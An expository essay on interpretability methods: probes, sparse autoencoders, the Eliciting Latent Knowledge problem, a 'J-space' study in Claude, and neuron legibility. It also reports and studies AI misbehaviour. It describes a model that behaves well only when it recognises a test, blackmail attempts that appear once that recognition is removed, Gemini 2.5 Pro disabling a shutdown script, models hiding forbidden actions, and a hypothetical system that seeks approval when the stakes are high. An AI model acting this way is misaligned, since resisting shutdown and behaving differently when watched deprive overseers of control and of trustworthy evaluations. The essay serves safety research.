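Sentiment is an easier target than eudaimonia. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nearly everyone calls the highest human good eudaimonia, but that people disagree about what it is. He thought it was excellent activity over a complete life, with friends and some luck. Epicurus identified the good life with pleasure, by which he mainly meant freedom from pain and worry, while the Stoics thought virtue was enough. Some modern philosophers hold that a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Psychologists disagree too. Carol Ryff's questionnaires measure six things, including purpose, personal growth and good relations with others, while many surveys just ask people how satisfied they are.

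All of these standards help a model trained on a library predict text. Continuing a lecture on Epicurus requires Epicurus's view, predicting a survey response requires knowing how people answer surveys, and continuing a novel in which a friend gives advice requires whatever the friend means by a good life. For most of the lives described in the library, these standards give the same answer. Someone with close friends and useful work usually enjoys life, is satisfied with it, and meets Aristotle's standard. The answers differ in unusual cases, such as a father who is quite content with television, a devoted carer who is exhausted, or a cheerful man whose friends secretly despise him. The model might have a separate direction for each standard, or it might equally have directions for company, purpose and enjoyment but none for a good life as a whole.

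The family can use the assistant without first settling the philosophical questions. But for a researcher to find the concept the family means, someone has to say which of these lives count as going well.

### Three ways of searching

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish researchers who start with a concept and look for the parts of the network that match it from those who take the network apart and ask what each piece does. Subtracting averages and training probes are examples of the first approach, and sparse autoencoders are an example of the second.

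A researcher can find a direction *w* for the concept by recording the model's activations on texts that contain it and texts that don't, then subtracting the second group's average from the first's. To score a new activation *h*, the researcher multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and adds up the products.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers, which average (3, 1, 2) for texts about flourishing, (3, 1, 0) for texts about mere pleasure and (0, 1, 0) for unrelated texts. Subtracting the unrelated average from the flourishing average gives the direction (3, 0, 2). The flourishing average's score on this direction is 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 13. Subtracting the pleasure average instead gives the direction (0, 0, 2).

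| Texts | Average activation | Score on (3, 0, 2) | Score on (0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | (3, 1, 2) | 13 | 4 |
| Mere pleasure | (3, 1, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| Unrelated | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both directions separate flourishing from unrelated texts perfectly, and a researcher who checked nothing else might call either of them "eudaimonia". But on (3, 0, 2), a pleasant evening scores more than two thirds as high as a flourishing life. A more intense pleasure, with activation (5, 1, 0), would score 15, which is higher than the flourishing life. An assistant that chose the father's week by this score could score very well by filling it with television and cake. The direction (0, 0, 2) ignores pleasure because the researcher subtracted it.

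(0, 0, 2) may still be the wrong direction. Suppose the flourishing texts came from thoughtful essays and the pleasure texts from advertisements, and that the average for official tax guidance is (0, 1, 2). The tax guidance would score 4, the same as flourishing, and the third number would be measuring serious prose. The remedy is to vary the comparisons. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) gives this some mathematical support by proving that contrasts between classes can identify hidden concepts of any kind if the classes are diverse enough. For the father, the texts should include virtuous people with terrible luck, popular people with nothing to do, and serious writing about plumbing.

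A probe is trained on the same labelled texts. Training starts with some direction *w*, converts each text's score into a probability that the concept is present, and adjusts *w* to reduce the errors. This takes into account how much the activations vary within each group, which subtraction ignores. Suppose that within each group the first number has a variance of 9 and the third has a variance of 1. If the numbers vary independently, the best separating direction divides each part of the difference by its variance, which turns (3, 0, 2) into (⅓, 0, 2). The three groups now score 5, 1 and 0. With the same texts, pleasure's score has dropped from about 70 per cent of flourishing's to 20 per cent.

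Sparse autoencoders need no labels. An autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to copy a model's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, called features:

```
z = f(W_enc h + b)       features: a long list, mostly zeros
h ≈ W_dec z + c          the activation, rebuilt from those features
```

Training rewards accurate copying and penalises the use of many features at once. Each feature has its own direction, a column of `W_dec`. These directions form a kind of dictionary, and the autoencoder builds every activation from a few of its entries. A person or another language model then names each feature after looking at the texts that activate it. In the three-number example, the dictionary might have entries at (1, 0, 0) for enjoyment and (0, 0, 1) for purpose, with (0, 1, 0) as the constant *c*. The autoencoder would rebuild the activation for a flourishing text as three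 parts enjoyment and two parts purpose, and the dictionary would have no entry for flourishing.

### How the methods compare

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on 500 concepts in two small Gemma models, with 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it read fluently. A low mark on any of these sharply lowers the combined score.

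| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Simple subtraction did as well as any other method at detecting concepts, but asking the model to include a concept worked far better than any of these ways of changing its activations. Counting words also scored well, which shows that a method can do well on such a test without any access to the model. Wu and colleagues also note that their list of concepts, which came from autoencoder labels, leans towards particular words and misses more abstract ideas. This limits what the results can tell us about eudaimonia, which is a very abstract concept.

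*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with five ordinary kinds of probe on 113 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers chose the best probe on one set of examples and tested it on another. They chose the autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, but including it among the options slightly lowered average performance. It also gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, the conditions in which they had expected a dictionary of concepts to help.

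Autoencoders may also miss rare concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. They tested four kinds of autoencoder, and all four reproduced the activations fairly well, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, both on how interpretable their features looked (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that two training runs of the same autoencoder from different random starts share only about 30 per cent of their features.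 An autoencoder feature labelled "flourishing" would therefore be worth investigating, but on its own it would be weak evidence that the model has such a concept.

Steering works better when the features are chosen more carefully. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched autoencoder features to the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On AxBench, steering with these features worked almost as well as a low-compute form of retraining, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) found directions by subtraction or probing and then used an autoencoder to clean them up,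 which raised steering success by between 4 and 16 per cent across six concepts. Both methods depend on labelled examples, so someone already has to know what they are looking for.

The weak steering of trained probes is not specific to AxBench. Sadeghi and Becker built a graded series of directions, from a probe-like direction that accounts for variation within each group to the plain difference between the groups' averages. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering also transferred between models less well than detection in 11 of 12 cases, although most of the gaps were too small to meet the standard Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. A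 researcher who found the best direction for detecting eudaimonia would still have to search separately for the best direction for steering.

The closest thing to a search for eudaimonia itself is an older study, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024). Freire, Tan and colleagues used pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. They took the direction along which one OpenAI model's representations of the scenarios varied most, and it ranked 73.9 per cent of the pairs correctly. A smaller model trained on the whole dataset ranked 74.6 per cent correctly. So a rough representation of wellbeing was prominent in the first model before anyone trained it on the task. But because people had ranked the scenarios by pleasantness, the study would have got much the same result from a model that represented pleasure,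 or people's opinions about it, and had no concept of a life going well as a whole.

### Separating eudaimonia from its neighbours

The easiest mistake is to take a direction that detects a word for one that represents the concept. To rule this out, a researcher can write about lives that go well without using "happy", "flourishing" or similar words, and add texts that use those words in other senses, such as "a flourishing trade in stolen bicycles". A direction for the concept should give high scores to the texts about good lives and low scores to the others. Wu and colleagues included negative examples of this kind in AxBench, and counting words still did well. A good average score is therefore not enough, and the researcher should check the difficult cases separately.

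A direction might instead represent what some philosopher thinks. We can test this by holding the life constant and changing who judges it. For example, a follower of Epicurus and a follower of Aristotle could each write an essay about a contented man who watches television all day. If the score changes with the essayist, the direction represents the opinion expressed in the text. If the score stays the same for both essayists but changes when the man takes up an absorbing hobby and makes friends, the direction represents something about his life. That could still be any of the standards philosophers have proposed, and no experiment on the model can show which is correct. The family has to use its examples to specify which standard it means.

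The hardest distinction to draw is between how a life is going and how people would rate it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates the problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and fix a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's activations may encode that the diamond is gone, so its owners train a "reporter", an additional network that reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

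Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator finds what the AI's world model represents about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match whenever the footage is accurate. When the thief puts up the picture, the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there, although the direct translator reports that it is gone.

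These correspond to the two candidates for *m* in the father's case, one based on his days and the other on his answers to the questionnaire. A probe trained on the family's ratings could match either, and a language model surely represents both, since it was trained on so much text about what people say. To tell which one the probe tracks, the researcher needs weeks when the two differ, such as a week when a chatbot flattered the father just before the questionnaire, or a splendid week when he answered gloomily because his knee hurt. Someone must also have found out how those weeks really went. A probe that still tracks his days in those weeks, rather than his answers, has passed a serious test.

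A reporter that passes these tests might still be simulating a better-informed family, one that knows about the chatbot and the knee. It would then fail on the next deception that nobody discovers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways of training a reporter to translate rather than simulate, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. For each, they could describe an AI for which training would still produce a simulator, for example because its world model was so unlike ours that translating it took more work than imitating a person. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case. Tests like the flattery and the sore knee are still a good deal of help to an engineer who only needs to rule out the most likely mistakes.

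### Is knowledge kept in one place?

Finding a concept would be most useful if the system stored all its knowledge of the subject in one place and retrieved it from there. Research on editing single facts suggests that language models, at least the older ones, did not work that way.

The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave a model a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled its representation of the tower so that it could no longer answer "Paris". They then restored the original activations one point at a time to see where the answer came back. Certain middle layers, at the last word of the tower's name, restored the answer best. They treated the weights of one such layer as a lookup table and calculated a small change that replaced the entry for the tower's location. The edited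 model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences with different wording.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* points out that the edit worked in only one direction. The model behaved as if the tower stood in Rome when asked about the tower, but did not mention the tower when the conversation was about Rome. Changing a fact about cheese also did not change the corresponding facts about particular kinds of cheese. A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would revise many other beliefs, such as those about skylines and train tickets.

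Later work found the same gaps on a larger scale. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) made about 5,000 edits and checked the facts that should change with them. If a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also conclude that Lily-Rose Depp is Jack's sister. The editing methods often failed to produce such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) also questioned the method used to locate facts. They found that the layer where restoring activations brought back a fact did not predict the best layer for changing it, and that edits to other layers often worked just as well. Evidently, finding a place where a fact has an effect does not show that the model stores it only there.

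The essay predicts that more capable systems will pool their knowledge across subjects, because a planner that works in many subjects has to combine facts from all of them. Current models are far more capable than the ones in these experiments, so they may already do this more. But a researcher who finds a direction for eudaimonia in stories about retired men should check whether it is also active in stories about a teenager choosing a course or a nurse considering night shifts. If it isn't, the model may evaluate those lives using a different representation, which would stay the same when the first is corrected.

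## Why can the computation stay opaque after the concept is found?

Suppose the family's assistant has to choose between two plans for the father's week. For each plan, its world model predicts how well his life would go and how much the family would approve, and gives each prediction a score.

| Plan | Predicted flourishing | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choir and walking group | 8 | 5 |
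| 2. Flattering chatbot | 3 | 9 |

System A ranks plans by flourishing, so it picks the choir. System B ranks them by approval, so it picks the chatbot. In both systems, a probe for flourishing reads 8 for the choir and 3 for the chatbot, because both make the same predictions. The systems differ in the weights that the next step applies to the flourishing and approval scores, which are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. Someone could find the concept of flourishing in a system, read it perfectly, and still not know whether the system's choices depend on it.

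### Telling the systems apart

To find out, a researcher can lower plan 1's flourishing score from 8 to 2 partway through the calculation. System A now compares 2 with 3 and switches to the chatbot. System B still compares 5 with 9, so its choice doesn't change.

The switch shows that flourishing affects A's choice, but other things may affect it too. A system that added the flourishing and approval scores would also choose plan 1 at first, by 13 to 12, and switch to plan 2 after the intervention, by 12 to 7. The researcher could distinguish this system from A by leaving flourishing unchanged and lowering plan 1's approval from 5 to 3. The adding system would then switch to plan 2, by 12 to 11, while A would keep plan 1.

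System C is harder to identify. It follows A's rule when little is at stake and B's rule when a lot is. While it plans the father's week, it passes every test that A passes. If the family later asks whether he should sell his house, it recommends whatever they will most approve of. The researcher can discover this by repeating the test at high stakes, but must first think to vary the stakes. If a rule might depend on any combination of 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations to try. Someone who could follow the computation from the predictions to the choice would see the condition without having to guess it.

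Interventions can also miss a dependence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists "self-repair" among the obstacles to understanding networks. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate. If A kept a second copy of its flourishing scores, lowering the scores in the first copy might change nothing, and A would look like B.

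Researchers can also examine a concept's outgoing connections. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report preliminary evidence that these connections help predict which features will change a model's behaviour when used for steering. In the example, flourishing would connect strongly to the ranking step in A and not at all in B, but a researcher would need to know which part of the network does the ranking to check this.

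### Why concepts might be easier to read than processes

Thane Ruthenis has offered a general reason to expect this situation. His reason extends an argument from an earlier post. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that a world model's concepts need a consistent format because many parts of the system, such as the planner and learned habits, have to look them up. These parts receive compressed messages from the world model and could not use them without a stable format.

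A process only has to accept inputs and produce outputs in the common format. Nothing outside it reads its inner steps, so training can leave them in any arrangement that works. Suppose a process has to pick the larger of two scores between 1 and 10. One network might subtract the scores and check the sign of the result, while another might have memorised the answers for all 100 pairs. Both would give the rest of the system the same outputs, but deciphering one would teach a researcher nothing about the other. Ruthenis therefore expects that researchers could decipher a world model all at once but would have to work out habits and goals one at a time.

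Plans are a partial exception, because a planner has to return to plans it made earlier and so needs a format that lasts. Ruthenis thinks this format may be more complicated than the world model's, and less like anything people use.

The argument is plausible, but it assumes that a system has separate parts with a channel between them. In a language model, every layer reads from the same list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. When a process spans several layers, other processes could therefore read its intermediate results, which may make them more legible than Ruthenis expects. The pressure toward a common format also depends on how many parts of the system read the information. If only the ranking step uses the approval score, the score could be in a format specific to that step, even though it belongs to the world model.

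The best evidence against a common format came from experiments on editing facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that researchers had not yet found the unified world model, and that the systems of the time were not capable enough to need a complete one. An AI that played chess and argued with people, but never did both at once, could keep two separate models. If it argued with its opponent during a game, it would need to combine them, because an angry opponent plays worse. Ruthenis also cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whose work suggests that the brain pools information from its many compartments when we are conscious of it and relies on simpler routines otherwise. If trained networks are similar, researchers should find a format that many processes read, and many other processes that bypass it.

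### A shared format inside Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding something much like this in their Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small nudge to the residual stream at a middle layer changes the final layer's numbers. The change is roughly proportional to the nudge, and the table of these proportions is the Jacobian. The Jacobian differs from text to text, so nudging in a given direction might raise the final score for "lonely" by 4 in one text, 2 in another and 0 in a third. The average, 2, measures the direction's general tendency to make the model say "lonely". Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 texts and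 all later positions in each.

```
J      = average of (change in final layer / change in this layer)
scores = W × normalise(J × h)       one score for each token
```

Here *h* is the activation and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for possible next tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. Each token has its own direction at each layer, and "J-space" is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

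They then tested whether the model uses these directions to reason as well as to speak. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

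The same direction can serve many processes. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction, in the same way each time, correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and a swap of double strength worked in 101. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. In the middle layers, the weights of the next block of neurons also amplified these directions about ten times as much as random ones. Attention heads carry information between positions in a text. Disabling the 1 per cent of heads that best relayed these directions cut the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations from 54 to 9 per cent.

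This is good evidence for the shared format that Ruthenis predicted, but the format holds only a small part of what the model represents. About 25 of the directions are active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted averages to make a probe for the unspoken step in each of 90 questions, and only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder changed it 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when they also prevented the remainder from altering the J-space. So a researcher who finds a concept with a probe may be reading mostly numbers that the model's reasoning barely uses.

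The experiment closest to systems A and B used passages in different languages. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and various tasks, and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it processed the question.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
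| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed "Spanish" in all four tasks, but only two of them, naming the language and naming the author, depended on it. The model must have used another representation of the language to continue the passage. Results were similar for eight passages. In another experiment, the model tracked the length of each line to break the next one in the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. A number appeared when the researchers asked how long the lines were, and changing it altered the model's answer but did not move the line breaks.

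An assistant could likewise use one representation to answer the family's questions about a good life and another to fill the father's diary. Correcting the first might improve its answers without changing what it books.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, across a range of layers. The model could still classify sentiment, find answers in a passage and recall facts for multiple-choice questions, but it lost most of its ability to answer questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held what the J-space otherwise would. The researchers call the remaining processing "automatic", but they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

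Even a concept in the J-space may have no effect on what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared much more strongly in the lens than when the answer began with the preferred option. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases.

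The lens also helped uncover a conditional rule like system C's. In a version of the blackmail dilemma, Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed no one in 180 attempts, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as it read the scenario. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it tried blackmail in 13 of the 180. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, although it still refused in the great majority of cases, usually on ethical grounds. Nanda and colleagues caution that, in an earlier experiment of this type, the direction for "this is a test" might have included some misalignment-related concepts, so that changing it caused bad behaviour directly. They doubt that this happened, but it is worth checking for.

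A training experiment gives further evidence that the J-space can govern behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in its J-space, and removing 176 directions for such words raised the score back to 0.22. In a second test, which measured deception in role-play, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

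The lens lists only single tokens, so a phrase such as "a life going well as a whole" might appear as scattered words or not at all. A list containing "father", "friends" and "lonely" doesn't show who is lonely, and some lists make no sense to anyone. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass the J-space entirely, so Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch misbehaviour.

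The comparison with the brain is looser than the name "global workspace" suggests. In Dehaene's theory, information enters the workspace in a sudden "ignition" and loops between regions of the brain. A language model has no such loops within a single pass through its layers, and Gurnee and colleagues did not show that it has separate specialised processors. They did find something like ignition when they blended the input for two countries. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network, the activations settled near one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they discussed the work with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while it was under way, and that Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their queries.

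Other people can try the lens on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of networks, offers readouts for several of them. *J-Space*, a tutorial on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that the method works outside Anthropic, but it can't confirm the success rates in the original experiments. The tutorial also concludes that the research doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

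### Tracing the steps between concepts

The lens shows which concepts are active and swaps show that they matter, but neither reveals how the network gets from one concept to the next. Gurnee and colleagues have not found what causes a concept to enter the J-space. Researchers need to trace the computation to find out.

The most developed method is the attribution graph, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a block of neurons' output from its input, so their features can stand in for the block's calculation. The researchers then run the model on one prompt and record its attention patterns. They build a substitute model from the transcoders, use the recorded attention patterns, and add a correction for the transcoders' errors so that the substitute's output exactly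 matches the original.

With all this held fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a feature for "retired" has activation 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature for "needs company", while "lives with family" has activation 1 and a connection of −1 to the same feature. They contribute 3 and −1, for a total of 2. The researchers draw each contribution as an arrow in the graph and remove the arrows that matter least. They then test the remaining graph by intervening in the original model. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Texas" as a step on the way to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California's changed the answer to Sacramento.

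In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Without the added corrections, the best substitute model in Ameisen's experiments chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

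A graph also describes only one prompt. For system C planning a week at low stakes, it would show an arrow from flourishing to the choice, as it would for A. It might show that a feature for "low stakes" contributed, which would be a useful hint, but it would not show what happens when the stakes are high. If C noticed the stakes by attending to a particular word, the graph would take that attention as given rather than explain it. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to close this gap in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by training separate transcoders for where attention heads attend, what information they carry, and the blocks of neurons.

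A graph's accuracy depends on how well its dictionary of features reproduces the model. Researchers can measure this by replacing a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and checking how well the model still predicts text. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did so in 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million features trained on GPT-4. The altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Nanda and colleagues wrote at the end of 2025 that the error in such dictionaries was still significant and showed no signs of going away, and that larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones miss. What a dictionary misses is therefore not just noise, and could include B's preference for approval.

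### Are neurons already legible?

If dictionaries lose so much, studying the network without them would help. Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons, the units that each produce one number in an activation, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

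In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was wrong. Cammarata blamed poor tools and faults in InceptionV1's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and no increase in size, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. The neuron for cats and cars had been responding to a V shape that both have.

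Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks neurons seem confusing mostly because their jobs expand step by step during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how researchers treat weak activations and what they count as one job.

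A companion paper followed in November from Goodfire, where Cammarata works. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, then tested whether these predicted when the neurons would fire. They conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable, though some of their examples are less tidy, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parts for each token) raised its prediction error by 2.9 per cent.

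That loss is smaller than it would be for many dictionaries, but small changes in prediction error can correspond to large changes in capability. Under a formula that Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted to much smaller models in 2020, training with a little over half the computing power would raise prediction error by roughly 2.9 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent of activations also don't belong to a small, fixed set of neurons, because different neurons fire strongly on different texts.

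The essay attracted enthusiasm, but also strong criticism for promising too much. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

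Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they may measure different things. In the opening example, a researcher could perfectly describe the neurons for flourishing and approval, and A and B would still look the same, because they differ in how later neurons combine the two. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its main blocks, each with thousands of inputs, so naming every neuron would give us something like a parts list, without showing how the parts work together. This would still be a great advance, since researchers could trace real components instead of a dictionary's approximations. If legible neurons also turn out to form legible circuits, Ruthenis was too pessimistic about processes.

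Even then, the descriptions can miss rare cases, because they come from the texts on which researchers watched the neurons fire. testingthewaters points out that one of the original reasons for taking networks apart was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that switched C from flourishing to approval might fire only when the stakes were high. If the texts contained few such cases, the neuron's description could leave them out, much as a hasty description of the Colorado neuron would omit tornadoes.

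Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who also responded to Cammarata's essay, had already described a less hopeful picture with colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision*. They think networks have some legible structure that accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also contribute to performance. In their view, past successes came from studying the legible structure, and researchers have made little progress on the rest.

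### Why two leading teams changed direction

For this reason, among others, Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Progress, including their own, had disappointed Nanda and colleagues. Newer models had also made the task harder, because an agent may write thousands of words of reasoning and call many software tools before it acts. It picks each word partly at random, so no single pass through the network contains the whole decision.

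Nanda and colleagues now choose a practical problem, try the simplest methods first, and measure success by whether those methods solve it. They say they spent much of 2024 improving how faithfully autoencoders copied activations, without knowing how faithful a copy had to be for any particular purpose. They learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false.

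Two examples show how far partial understanding can go. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in its existing tests, but suspected that the model recognised them as tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this recognition, computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. In both cases the researchers already had a good idea of which condition to vary, so their task was easier than discovering an unsuspected condition like C's.

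Nanda and colleagues still think full reverse-engineering is one of several worthwhile bets. A reader commented on their post that nobody could have predicted the benefits of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, and that insisting on a clear path to impact steers people away from such work. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden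 actions. Such investigations often depend on determining what the model was representing when it acted.

It is also becoming more urgent to read activations directly, even without a full explanation of how the network computes them, because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to its behaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

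## Where are emotions in a learned system, and what do they do?

Language models represent emotions as directions in their activations, and pushing the activations along some of these directions changes what a model does. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. In this study, Anthropic's interpretability team looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested what they do.

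The family's assistant could represent the father's loneliness without being in a state that changes its own choices. Even if it were in such a state, it might not feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues test for the representations and their effect on choices, but stress that their results aren't evidence about whether the model feels anything. They call behaviour "functional emotions" when it resembles that of a person experiencing an emotion and the model's emotion concepts help to cause it.

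### Extracting 171 emotion vectors

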